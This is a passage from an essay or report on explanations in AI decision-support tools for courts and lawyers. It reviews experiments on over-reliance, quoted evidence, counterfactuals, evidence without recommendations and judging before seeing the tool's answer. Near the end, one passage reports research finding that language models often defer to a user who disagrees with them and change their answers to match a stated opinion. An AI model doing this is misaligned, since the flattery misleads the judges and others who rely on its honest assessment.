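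The first argument is much stronger, but it concerns decisions in which a machine has replaced the human. A judge who uses a decision-support tool still feels the pressure that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues describe, as long as she has to work out and defend the reasons herself. The tool's explanation can then improve her decision, for example by showing her a payment date she had missed. If she copies the tool's rationale into her ruling, she no longer feels that pressure, and the debtor receives reasons that did not constrain anyone's decision.

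Slosser and Olsen's standard applies only to the finished reasons, so it cannot be used to tell whether a judge exercised her own judgment or satisfied the duty to give reasons with a pasted paragraph. South African and Canadian courts have treated an arbitrator's own judgment as part of what the parties are owed, so a judge who only pasted would have failed them even if her result was right.

Decisions made with a tool therefore require more than the ordinary duty. The court should keep the tool's recommendation and reasons in the file, with a short note of which points the judge checked, and let the parties see all of it. A debtor who saw that the recommendation cited only page 3 could then ask why the ruling did not mention page 41.

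## Whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

In experiments, only some kinds of explanation have helped people notice wrong advice, mostly those that make an answer quick to check. Many explanations lead people to follow more advice, whether it is good or bad. Laws that require explanations are based on the assumption that people who can see the basis for a recommendation will be better at noticing when it is wrong.

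### How the research developed

In a widely cited 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice, according to the summary in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). A tool can give a reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and a reader who cannot test the reason can judge only how convincing it sounds.

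Vasconcelos and colleagues found an exception in 2023. Participants solving mazes with simulated AI advice relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made it easier to check. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of conversations with language models, also cites evidence that people over-rely less when checking is more worthwhile.

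Both results fit Fok and Weld's argument for explanations that people can verify. However, Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance on average, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions brought no further improvement. That average combines explanations that make checking easier with others that don't, so we can't use it to decide whether a court's tool should show its evidence.

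### Reviewing default judgments with quoted evidence

The best evidence on a court task comes from a study of the Default Assistant, the Stanford tool that supports its recommendations with quotations from the file. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, May 2026) reports a controlled study with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, which a research attorney from the court helped to design, each student had up to ten minutes to review each of 12 real debt cases. The researchers randomly chose which students had the Default Assistant, and the others worked from the same files and checklist without it. An answer counted as right if it matched the conclusion of at least two of three trained research assistants.

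Students with the tool were right on about 93% of requirements, compared with 88% for the others, a difference of 4.9 percentage points. They also spent 12.6 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. Their confidence rose only slightly, by an amount that was not statistically significant. The table covers 217 case reviews in each group. "Tool alone" is the share of the tool's own recommendations that were right, and the numbers of defects caught are calculated from the published rates.

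| Requirement | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool | Tool alone | Time saved | Defects caught without tool | Defects caught with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment within four years | 78% | 88% | 86% | 33% | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% | 30% | 14 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 91% | 89% | 31% | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
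| Chain of ownership of the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% | 19% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Sworn declaration | 96% | 99% | 98% | 30% | No defects | No defects |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 90% | 93% | 23% | 11 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant for the last payment and the written-off balance, where errors fell by 47% and 53%. A reviewer has to search many pages to find either one, and a quotation with a link saves most of that search. In July 2026, Worledge and colleagues published a new version based on a cleaned set of cases, in which the relative gain in accuracy was 6.0% instead of 5.6% and the time saving was unchanged.

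Students with the tool caught slightly fewer defects on two requirements. They found 16 wrong or unproven addresses, compared with 18 for unassisted students, and 13 faulty written-off balances, compared with 14. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. But the written-off balance requirement also had the larger of the two significant falls in errors, so anyone who saw only its accuracy figure would assume the tool had helped students find more defects there.

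The tool mostly kept students from rejecting valid claims. The published rates imply that the unassisted students made about 178 errors and the assisted students about 103. Of the 75 avoided errors, about 69 were false alarms, in which a student decided that a creditor had failed a requirement it had met. The other six were missed defects.

The court has the opposite problem of granting requests it should reject. In a random sample of 100 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented judgment, and the court had rejected none of the 100 on the requirements they audited. A debtor who never responds to the lawsuit benefits when a reviewer notices a defect, such as a debt that is too old, but not when reviewers reject fewer valid claims. The results for catching defects are mildly encouraging. Assisted students rejected 86% of the cases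 with the most serious kind of defect, compared with 79% for unassisted students.

The benefit could be larger in court, where staff have less time for each case than the students had. Court staff also lack a standard checklist like the one in the study, which may have helped the unassisted students. The benefit could also be smaller, because staff attorneys have reviewed hundreds of these files and the students had reviewed none. The four-hour study was too short to test whether people become careless after months with a tool that is usually right.

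The study also does not show what the quotations contributed, because no group saw the recommendations alone. Students had either recommendations with quotations or no tool. Someone who copied every recommendation without opening a quotation would have been right about 92.6% of the time, 4.3 points more often than students without the tool. Students with the tool improved on that group by 4.9 points.

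The students were more accurate than the tool on the last payment, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. They were less accurate than the tool on whether the request matched the complaint, so they must also have overridden some correct recommendations. But the averages are also close to what one would see if most students followed the tool most of the time. Researchers would need to compare these students with students who had no quotations to learn whether the quotations helped them judge the recommendations better.

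Worledge and colleagues also checked the tool for bias, which quotations would not reveal. They ran 155 cases through it with defendants' names that suggested different races and genders. Its average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups.

### Judges who saw hypothetical defendants

Counterfactuals were much less useful to judges. For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues interviewed eight sitting state judges who already worked with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Each judge read realistic bail cases with a PSA report and talked through a decision. The interviewer then showed the judge single changes to the defendant's record, such as one more missed hearing, that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient. After seeing these, the judge was asked whether to revise the decision.

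At first the judges almost always thought the facts had changed. One wanted to know what the new pending charge was. Others could not see how the same defendant could deserve both a stricter and a more lenient recommendation. When the interviewers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges set them aside, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Before the last four interviews, the researchers added a live training session. Nearly all of those judges could then explain what a counterfactual was, but they still responded the same way.

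Yacoby and colleagues had hoped that the counterfactuals would show how sensitive the tool was to each fact, but most of the judges never took them as information about the tool. The researchers attribute this to legal training. A judge in an injury case often asks whether the victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but not how she would treat a defendant with a different past.

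The judges had a point, because in the earlier shoplifting example, a score without the pending charge is useful only because the charge may no longer exist. If nobody disputed the charge, that score would describe a different defendant. One of the eight judges imagined a similar use. If a defendant had missed a hearing years ago but had since been through treatment and turned his life around, the judge would want to know how much the old absence added to the recommendation. The judge expected to use this in a hearing, where lawyers could supply the background, but not when deciding on paper.

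A simpler explanation might have helped more. Another judge objected that a young defendant with no criminal record had scored 2 for new criminal activity. The score probably reflected the defendant's age, and a list of the points for each factor would have made that clear.

Eight judges are too few to show how common these reactions are. The cases also had no known right answer, so the interviews could not test whether counterfactuals help judges reject wrong recommendations. They did reveal a risk that a judge might mistake a hypothetical conviction for a real one and detain someone because of it.

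### Summaries and highlighting for law students

Highlighting has a better record, at least for speed. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues asked 206 students from nine American law schools to read three legal complaints and answer questions about them. They randomly assigned each student to receive a one-sentence AI summary of every complaint, AI highlighting of the text, both, or neither. The shading of each word showed how much the word influenced the model's summary, so the highlighting was an explanation of the summary.

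Students with neither aid took just over 22 minutes, and those with highlighting alone took just under 16, a saving of about 30%. The summary alone saved no time. Students with both aids seemed to take longer than those with highlighting alone, although the evidence for that difference is weaker. Average accuracy on the questions was between 85% and 88% in all four groups, and neither aid changed students' opinions about whether the plaintiff should win.

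The fastest students saw the highlighting but not the summary it explained, so the highlighting cannot have helped them evaluate the AI's output. It probably helped them find their way around the complaint. Nielsen and colleagues had not expected this, since nobody had trained the model to highlight text for human readers.

The experiment also could not show whether students would catch a bad summary, because Nielsen and colleagues used only the complaints, 58 out of 100, whose summaries two attorneys had both judged good enough to publish. Working faster with equal accuracy is a good result when the software highlights the right passages, but if it highlights the wrong ones, readers might only reach a mistake sooner.

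### Sources, evidence and written reasons

In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations alone made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), who review the experiment in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

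But Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, point out that Kim's participants clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. The benefit may therefore have come from how credible the links looked rather than from what the pages said, and in court a credible-looking link would be a poor substitute for reading the source.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a clearer success. Participants rated the accuracy of a chatbot's statements about a dataset. Compared with no explanation, citations linking to the steps of the analysis led participants to rate correct statements as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate. When a statement was wrong, citations also worked better than showing the code behind the statement, probably because the steps were easier to follow. However, participants only rated accuracy and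 did not make decisions with anything at stake.

Warren and colleagues recruited 208 people online to assess eight factual claims each, using an AI system that was correct on half of them. For each claim, everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict. One group also got a written explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got neither. Participants then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

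Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and the verdict of an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also got written explanations. Separately, half of all participants saw the AI's verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone, alongside its overall verdict. The table shows how often people in the two experiments accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice.

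| Experiment | What people saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Evidence, no explanation | 72.8% | 64.5% |
| Warren and colleagues | Evidence and reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 60.5% |
| Warren and colleagues | Evidence and reasons for the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| Mishra and colleagues | No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Written explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
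| Mishra and colleagues | Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Overall and separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Neither experiment found that written reasons made people better at telling right advice from wrong. In both, people who read reasons for a verdict accepted right advice slightly more often and rejected wrong advice slightly less often. The differences between Warren's three groups were not statistically significant. Among Mishra's participants, the increase in accepting right advice was significant, but the decrease in rejecting wrong advice was not.

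Warren's participants rejected wrong advice much more often than Mishra's did, perhaps partly because they had the evidence documents. But Warren's AI was wrong twice as often, which gives people more reason to be suspicious, and choosing to do more research is easier than contradicting a verdict. Everyone in Warren's experiment had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done without it.

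In the experiment, 83% of participants who got no explanation opened every evidence document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. Reading less did not measurably harm participants' decisions, and some said a mismatch between the explanation and the evidence had helped them spot an error. Still, a court that adds a fluent rationale to its quotations should expect staff to open fewer of the quotations.

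Mishra's participants made better decisions overall with explanations, even though they caught no more mistakes. The AI was right in three cases out of four, so accepting more of its advice was bound to help:

0.75 × 4.7 points gained − 0.25 × 2.3 points lost = 2.9 points

Seeing the separate verdicts had a similar but riskier effect. People accepted right advice 4.9 points more often and rejected wrong advice 6.1 points less often. If they reacted the same way to a tool that was right less than about 55% of the time, their decisions would get worse.

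People trusted the AI more when the verdicts from the photographs and the technical details agreed, although the researchers had chosen listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. People made no use of conflicts between the two verdicts. This is a problem for explanations with separate steps. A judge may reject a wrong step if the explanation shows the evidence she needs to test it, but a row of steps marked "Satisfied" may only reassure her.

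Warnings help little unless they are specific. Blanchard and colleagues report that a standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. The cautions that Wisconsin attaches to COMPAS scores are mostly general.

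### Why accepting a ruling does not show it is right

Explanations also affect the people who lose in court. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, described research from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, others an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest none.

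Both kinds of explanation increased trust. On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation. This seems to have been mainly because people felt the court had treated them with respect.

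The researchers present this as a way for courts to strengthen trust, and they are partly right. A person who loses a case deserves to understand why, and a hopeless appeal wastes her money and time. But appeals are also one of the main ways courts discover mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 people lose their cases, that 100 of the rulings are wrong, and that 30% of the losers would appeal. If explanations cut that rate to 24%, whether or not the ruling is right, they prevent 54 appeals against correct rulings but also leave six more wrong rulings unreviewed.

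With a useful explanation, the 900 people who rightly lost would appeal less often, because they could see that the ruling was sound, while the 100 who wrongly lost would appeal at least as often as before, because they could see what had gone wrong. An average intention to appeal cannot show whether that happened. The Dublin results are at least consistent with Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' warning about fluent explanations. But participants were only imagining a case, and people with a real judgment against them may react differently.

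Whether people accept a decision also depends heavily on whether it favours them. A team including the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer ran an online experiment with 929 participants in which AI systems decided how to allocate resources. Whether the outcome favoured the participant was the strongest single predictor of whether they found the decision fair, trusted the system and accepted the result. A creditor who wins a default judgment on a debt that is too old to sue over has no reason to complain about the tool.

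Users' satisfaction with a tool is no better as evidence. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people shopping for cars preferred searching with a language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Yet much of the evidence on legal tools is of this kind. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in British justice, finds that evaluations rely on users' own reports of time saved and satisfaction. It found no study of how these tools affected the people whose legal problems they handled.

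### The comparison still missing for legal work

On the whole, these studies agree that people catch more wrong advice when they can check it easily, and that explanations they cannot check mainly make advice more persuasive. Almost all of the evidence comes from mazes, factual questions and other tasks outside the law. The two controlled experiments on legal work involved students, and neither compared the same recommendations with and without their evidence. Worledge and colleagues' measure of over-reliance can identify mistakes the tool introduced, but not mistakes the quotations prevented.

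The missing experiment would give court staff the same recommendations in three forms: alone, with written reasons, and with quoted evidence. A fourth group would work without the tool. Everyone would have only the few minutes the court actually allows. The researchers would report separately how often staff accepted right recommendations and how often they caught wrong ones. They should also keep a separate count of errors caused when the tool never found the right page.

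Such an experiment would have to be large, because the Default Assistant is wrong on only about 7% of requirements. Suppose that staff catch 40% of wrong recommendations without quotations, and that researchers want a good chance (80%) of detecting a rise to 50%. By the standard formula, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384 wrong recommendations.

With seven requirements per case, there would be about one wrong recommendation in every two cases on average, so each group would have to review roughly 740 cases, more than three times as many as in the Stanford study. The true number would be higher still, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Researchers could use fewer cases by planting extra errors, but if a tool was wrong as often as Mishra's, staff would soon distrust it, and researchers would learn little about ordinary work.

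Courts already order lawyers to check AI output carefully, without knowing how well such checks work. Williams says this substitutes process for evidence, and calls for shared measures of error and ways to test tools on confidential files. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court before it adopts the Default Assistant permanently. That study would be a good opportunity to add a group that sees no quotations. Judges might reasonably refuse to decide real debtors' cases with a version they expect to be worse, but staff could review closed files instead.

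## Tools that give evidence and no recommendation

A decision-support tool can leave out the recommendation and show the judge only the evidence for and against each option. In one experiment, members of the public using this design followed fewer of the software's mistakes but also missed more of its correct answers. The main comparisons used house prices and word puzzles, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen in court.

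### Bluster and Prudence

Miller introduces the idea with two friends who have both shown good judgment. Bluster always recommends a decision, even when unsure, and then gives reasons for it. Prudence asks what the other person is thinking of doing, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative, but never recommends a decision. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

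Most explained recommendations work like Bluster's advice. Suppose a tool recommends detaining a defendant and lists his pending charge and missed hearing. A judge who is considering release with text-message reminders learns why the tool recommends detention but not what evidence supports reminders. If she asks why it did not recommend release, a typical explanation gives only reasons against it. Miller argues that such a tool takes control from her because it determines which option she gets feedback on. She may also fixate on that option and stop looking for evidence about the others.

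In Miller's alternative, called evaluative AI, a judge would propose release with reminders and the tool would return the evidence for and against it. She could then ask for the same evidence about detention. The tool may also shorten a long list of options. In Miller's example, software for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven diagnoses to three, and a doctor who selects one sees which features of the lesion support it and which count against it.

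Miller draws on research into how experts decide, including a study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who decided best quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Judges can work this way too, if they are willing to give up their first conclusion after hearing both sides.

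The combined explanation for the debt claim with two payment dates already included an argument against the recommendation. Miller would also remove the recommendation itself, so the practical question is how much difference removing it makes.

### Weight of evidence

Some of these tools use a measure called weight of evidence to show how strongly a fact supports an option:

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [P(*x* | *h*) ÷ P(*x* | not *h*)]

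Here *h* is a hypothesis, such as "the creditor sued in time", and *x* is a fact in the file. The formula compares how often the fact appears when the hypothesis is true with how often it appears when the hypothesis is false. A fact with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, one with a negative weight counts against it, and one with a weight of zero does neither.

Suppose a court has checked many old debt files by hand and found the invented percentages below. The weights use natural logarithms.

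| Fact in the file | Claims in time | Late claims | Weight for "in time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint gives a payment date within four years | 98% | 90% | +0.09 |
| Account history shows no payment within four years | 5% | 60% | −2.48 |
| **Total** | | | **−2.40** |

The complaint is very weak evidence because creditors nearly always give a date within the limit, even when the claim is late. The account history is much stronger evidence because it rarely shows such a gap when the claim is in time.

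Turning the total into a probability also requires starting odds, the odds that the claim is in time before anyone opens the file. If 95% of creditors sue in time, those odds are 19 to 1. The two facts reduce them to about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. Because the claim is still more likely to be in time than late, a tool that made recommendations might print "Satisfied". A tool that shows only the weights leaves the starting odds to the judge. This suits a court, because whether she may count other creditors' punctuality in this creditor's favour is a legal question.

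Adding the weights assumes that the facts are independent once we know whether the claim is in time. If the file contains two printouts of the same account history, the sum counts one record twice. The user may also think that a fact should not count at all. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) suggests multiplying each weight by the importance the user gives that fact. A doctor could set the importance of dense hair in a picture of a mole to zero, and a judge could do the same with the creditor's size. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working skin-cancer tool that shows such weights, but leaves its evaluation by medical experts to future work.

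### Evidence compared with recommendations

Le and colleagues asked 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. A model also predicted each price, and participants did not know that it was wrong on half of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the weight each fact carried for the predicted price. Another group saw the same weights without the prediction, and a third saw the weights for all three prices, also without it.

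| What people saw | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

People get a lower Brier score, which is better, when they are confident about right answers and unsure about wrong ones. People who saw evidence on all three prices scored significantly better than both other groups, though the difference was small. All three groups took about 18 minutes.

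The middle row helps separate the effect of hiding the prediction from the effect of showing evidence on every price. Hiding the prediction cut agreement with wrong predictions by about 20 points, whether people saw evidence on one price or on all three. But people who saw evidence for only one unnamed price also rejected many correct predictions, and showing evidence on every price mostly fixed this. In a follow-up, 95 other people explained their answers, and those who saw evidence for an unnamed price often ignored it, apparently because they could not tell what it supported. A court that deleted a tool's recommendation but kept the reasons for it could expect similar problems.

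Testing with a model that is wrong half the time favours any design that makes people follow it less. Compared with people who saw the prediction, those who saw all the evidence rejected wrong predictions 20.6 points more often and right ones 6.6 points more often. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate tool, showing them the evidence instead of the prediction would do more harm than good once the tool was right more than about 76% of the time. The true break-even point would be lower, since a person who rejects a wrong price may pick the other wrong one. The Default Assistant is right on about 93% of requirements. Staff might rely more on a tool they knew to be that accurate, but this experiment does not show that removing the assistant's recommendations would reduce errors.

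*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) asked 290 people whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Most had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The study found no difference in accuracy between the groups, but people who saw the system's recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people without AI did. This shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation, and it persisted when people could explore other interpretations alongside the recommendation. Knowing more about the task did not prevent it. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation required about as much evidence as people without AI.

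This result supports Miller's claim better than the accuracy figures do, because the recommendation changed people's judgments even when they could explore alternatives. The shift matters in court even if the number of errors stays the same, because the law decides how much proof a party needs. A judge who sees "Satisfied" and then accepts weaker proof of a payment has lowered the standard for the creditor, perhaps without noticing. The result is still tentative. People without AI were very reluctant to accept a theme, so some lowering of their standard may have been an improvement. The evidence-only group also shifted about half as much as the group given a bare recommendation, though its shift was not statistically significant.

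### Tests with doctors

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of the development of a tool that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians at a Norwegian hospital tried the tool on nine infants. The hospital allowed the developers to show the tool's prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment.

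At first the clinicians saw only a percentage for the risk of cerebral palsy. When it was 1% for an infant who slightly worried them, one asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The developers made a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the parts with high scores. They had expected to need technical explanations of the model instead. For the eighth infant, the tool predicted a 76% risk, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. One of them wondered what she had missed, watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

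The graph gave the clinicians something they could judge for themselves, so they neither adopted nor dismissed the prediction. A link to the right page of a court file could do the same for a judge. But nine infants are too few to show whether the tool improved decisions, and the study was about trust, not accuracy. Also, if the model missed a sign of the condition, the graph would give clinicians no reason to replay that part.

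In *From Oracular to Judicial* (2025), Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues tested a tool closer to Miller's proposal. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists diagnosed 18 difficult X-rays, then saw one highlighted image supporting a fracture and another supporting no fracture. Experienced users became more accurate on complex cases, while less experienced users benefited less. Everyone saw the opposing images on a second look, so the second look itself may explain some of the improvement.

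Lawyers can already buy a similar tool. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* describes a Westlaw research tool that, according to its brochure, produces a memo with arguments on both sides and cases supporting each. The brochure is the seller's description and does not show whether judges decide better with such a memo.

### Deciding before seeing the tool's answer

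A tool can also protect the user's judgment by delaying its recommendation. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

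Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that initially withheld an AI's suggestion while people chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Depending on the design, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, ask for it, or wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with explanations alone, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Miller adds that overall performance did not differ significantly. The poor ratings are consistent with an analysis of more than 100 studies, reported in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

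Many public bodies show officials a system's assessment before they make their own. In Catalonia's prisons, officials see a risk rating from a system called RisCanvi and then confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that officials disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the inmates rated high-risk reoffend.

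One experiment tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI system's assessment. The participants, 150 people in Spain, received three invented criminal cases with witness statements and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last case, the supposed AI system's assessment contradicted the statements. Of those who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

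Most of this advantage disappeared at the next step. When the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the assessment first. Only 10 of the 74 who had judged first adopted the system's answer, but another 32 chose "medium". A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, again found that judging first did not protect people once they saw the wrong assessment.

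Answering before consulting the tool therefore lets a judge form an independent judgment but does not ensure that she keeps it. A court could record her first answer and ask her to give a reason for any change. Agudo and colleagues would go further and have another person or a committee resolve disagreements. In the earlier example, where the judge and the tool disagree in 29 cases out of 100, those 29 cases would need a second review.

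Experts may rely too little on AI advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who gave their own answer first made less use of the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. But Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment on pretrial risk in which people predicted most accurately when they made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then revised theirs. Judges who routinely reject good recommendations might benefit less from estimating first than judges who accept bad ones.

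### Evidence that points to one answer

A tool's evidence can favour an option even when the tool doesn't recommend one. In the house-price experiment, anyone could work out from the model's weights which of the three prices the evidence favoured. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price when the right answer was high, and all participants chose medium even though the tool had not recommended it.

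Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* that the tool show its preference by ranking the options and let the user dispute any piece of evidence, its weight or the ranking itself. They do not regard the ranking as a final decision, but a judge could easily treat the first option as a recommendation. Miller warned in 2023 that showing a probability for each option might make people fixate on the most likely one.

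The more useful part of the proposal is that one fact can count against another fact as well as against an outcome. In the debt file, the account history ends in February 2021, so it is poor evidence that the defendant paid nothing in May. The judge could attach that objection to the account history, which a simple list of weights would not allow, and see how the ranking changes.

A language model playing Prudence may also defer to the judge's opinion. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models often give way when a user disagrees with them in conversation, but frequently identify the right answer when comparing the same two answers side by side. In the hint tests, a user's stated opinion could also change the model's answer. It would therefore be safer to have the model prepare both sides before the judge reveals her view, although Miller's design starts with her proposal.

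### Time and high-volume courts

Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person responsible has time to explore. He expects it to take more mental effort and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. Le and colleagues found no difference in time, but in Benk and Miller's experiment people without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per answer, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given only a recommendation.

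If the same gap applied to the seven requirements in a Los Angeles debt case, it would add more than two minutes to a review that now takes about four. For 30,000 requests a year, that adds up to more than 1,100 hours of staff time. This estimate is unreliable for budgeting because the gap comes from word puzzles, but a court would need to find roughly that much time or use the method for fewer questions.

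Posner and Saran imagine that AI could one day resolve certain low-stakes disputes by applying rules mechanically, subject to review by human judges. This would save more time than any tool that only displays evidence, but it is risky for default judgments because a debtor who never answered the lawsuit is unlikely to ask for a review.

A court could instead keep the software's recommendations on requirements where all the documents agree, and show only the evidence for each side where the documents conflict. In the debt case, staff would then spend the extra time only on the date of the last payment. This depends on the software finding the conflict, so the court would also have to check a random sample of files in which the software found none.

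### A judge who hears both parties

In court, a judge hears opposing evidence from lawyers who each recommend a result and defend it, rather than from one adviser who presents the evidence without a recommendation. In *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi (2025) plans to test a similar arrangement with clinicians and medical students, comparing one system that argues for two diagnoses with two systems that argue for one each. Fregosi thinks people may take a disagreement between two systems more seriously than one system that appears to contradict itself, but expects a single recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses than either arrangement.

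If one program writes the arguments for both sides, any page it never retrieved will be missing from both. Opposing lawyers search separately, and each has a motive to find what the other left out. Fregosi's explanations are also designed to persuade and are "not necessarily factual", whereas a lawyer may not invent evidence for a client. A tool for judges would therefore need to link the claims on both sides to the case file.

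Arguments of equal length can also make a weak case look as good as a strong one. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the burden of proof determines who loses. If the creditor has to prove that it sued in time and the judge finds the two payment dates equally believable, she should refuse judgment. She cannot see that from two columns of evidence unless the tool also shows who has to prove what.

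When both parties have lawyers, the judge usually hears the main arguments on each side, so the tool may help most by showing the judge a page that neither lawyer mentioned. In a default case, the tool could also supply part of the case the absent debtor might have made.

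## Explanations to clients and to people without a lawyer

A client decides whether to settle her lawsuit, but she may never see the software's output. Her lawyer reads it, checks it and advises her. He needs enough information from the tool to justify his advice, and his explanation must give her enough to choose between her options. A person without a lawyer has to both check the output and decide whether to settle.

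### What the client decides

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of professional conduct, which states adapt into binding rules for their lawyers. Under Rule 1.2, the client decides the aims of the case, including whether to accept a settlement. The lawyer has more say over the means, such as which motions to file, and is responsible for the quality of the advice. For example, the lawyer has to judge whether a claim meets the filing deadline, and the client may rely on that judgment. But the client must decide whether to accept $60,000 now or pursue a chance of twice as much in two years, because the choice depends on her debts, her health and how she feels about a trial.

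Kansas Judicial Branch's *Rule 240 1.4* uses the ABA's wording of Rule 1.4(b), which requires a lawyer to explain as much as is "reasonably necessary" for the client to make informed decisions about the case. A comment in North Dakota Courts' version gives the example of a negotiation, where the lawyer should tell the client the relevant facts and take other reasonable steps to let the client decide on a serious offer. New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.4. Client Communications* is more specific and requires the lawyer to explain the practical aspects of the matter and the alternative courses of action.

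The client takes part only as far as she is "willing and able", in the words of the Kansas comment, so she can tell her lawyer to do whatever he thinks best. Unlike a judge, she may hand over the decisions in her case because the claim is hers, and her lawyer at least knows that she is relying on him.

Medical law is more specific about what a patient needs to know. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician did not warn a diabetic woman of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician thought that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby suffered severe injuries. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell a patient about reasonable alternatives and any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant.

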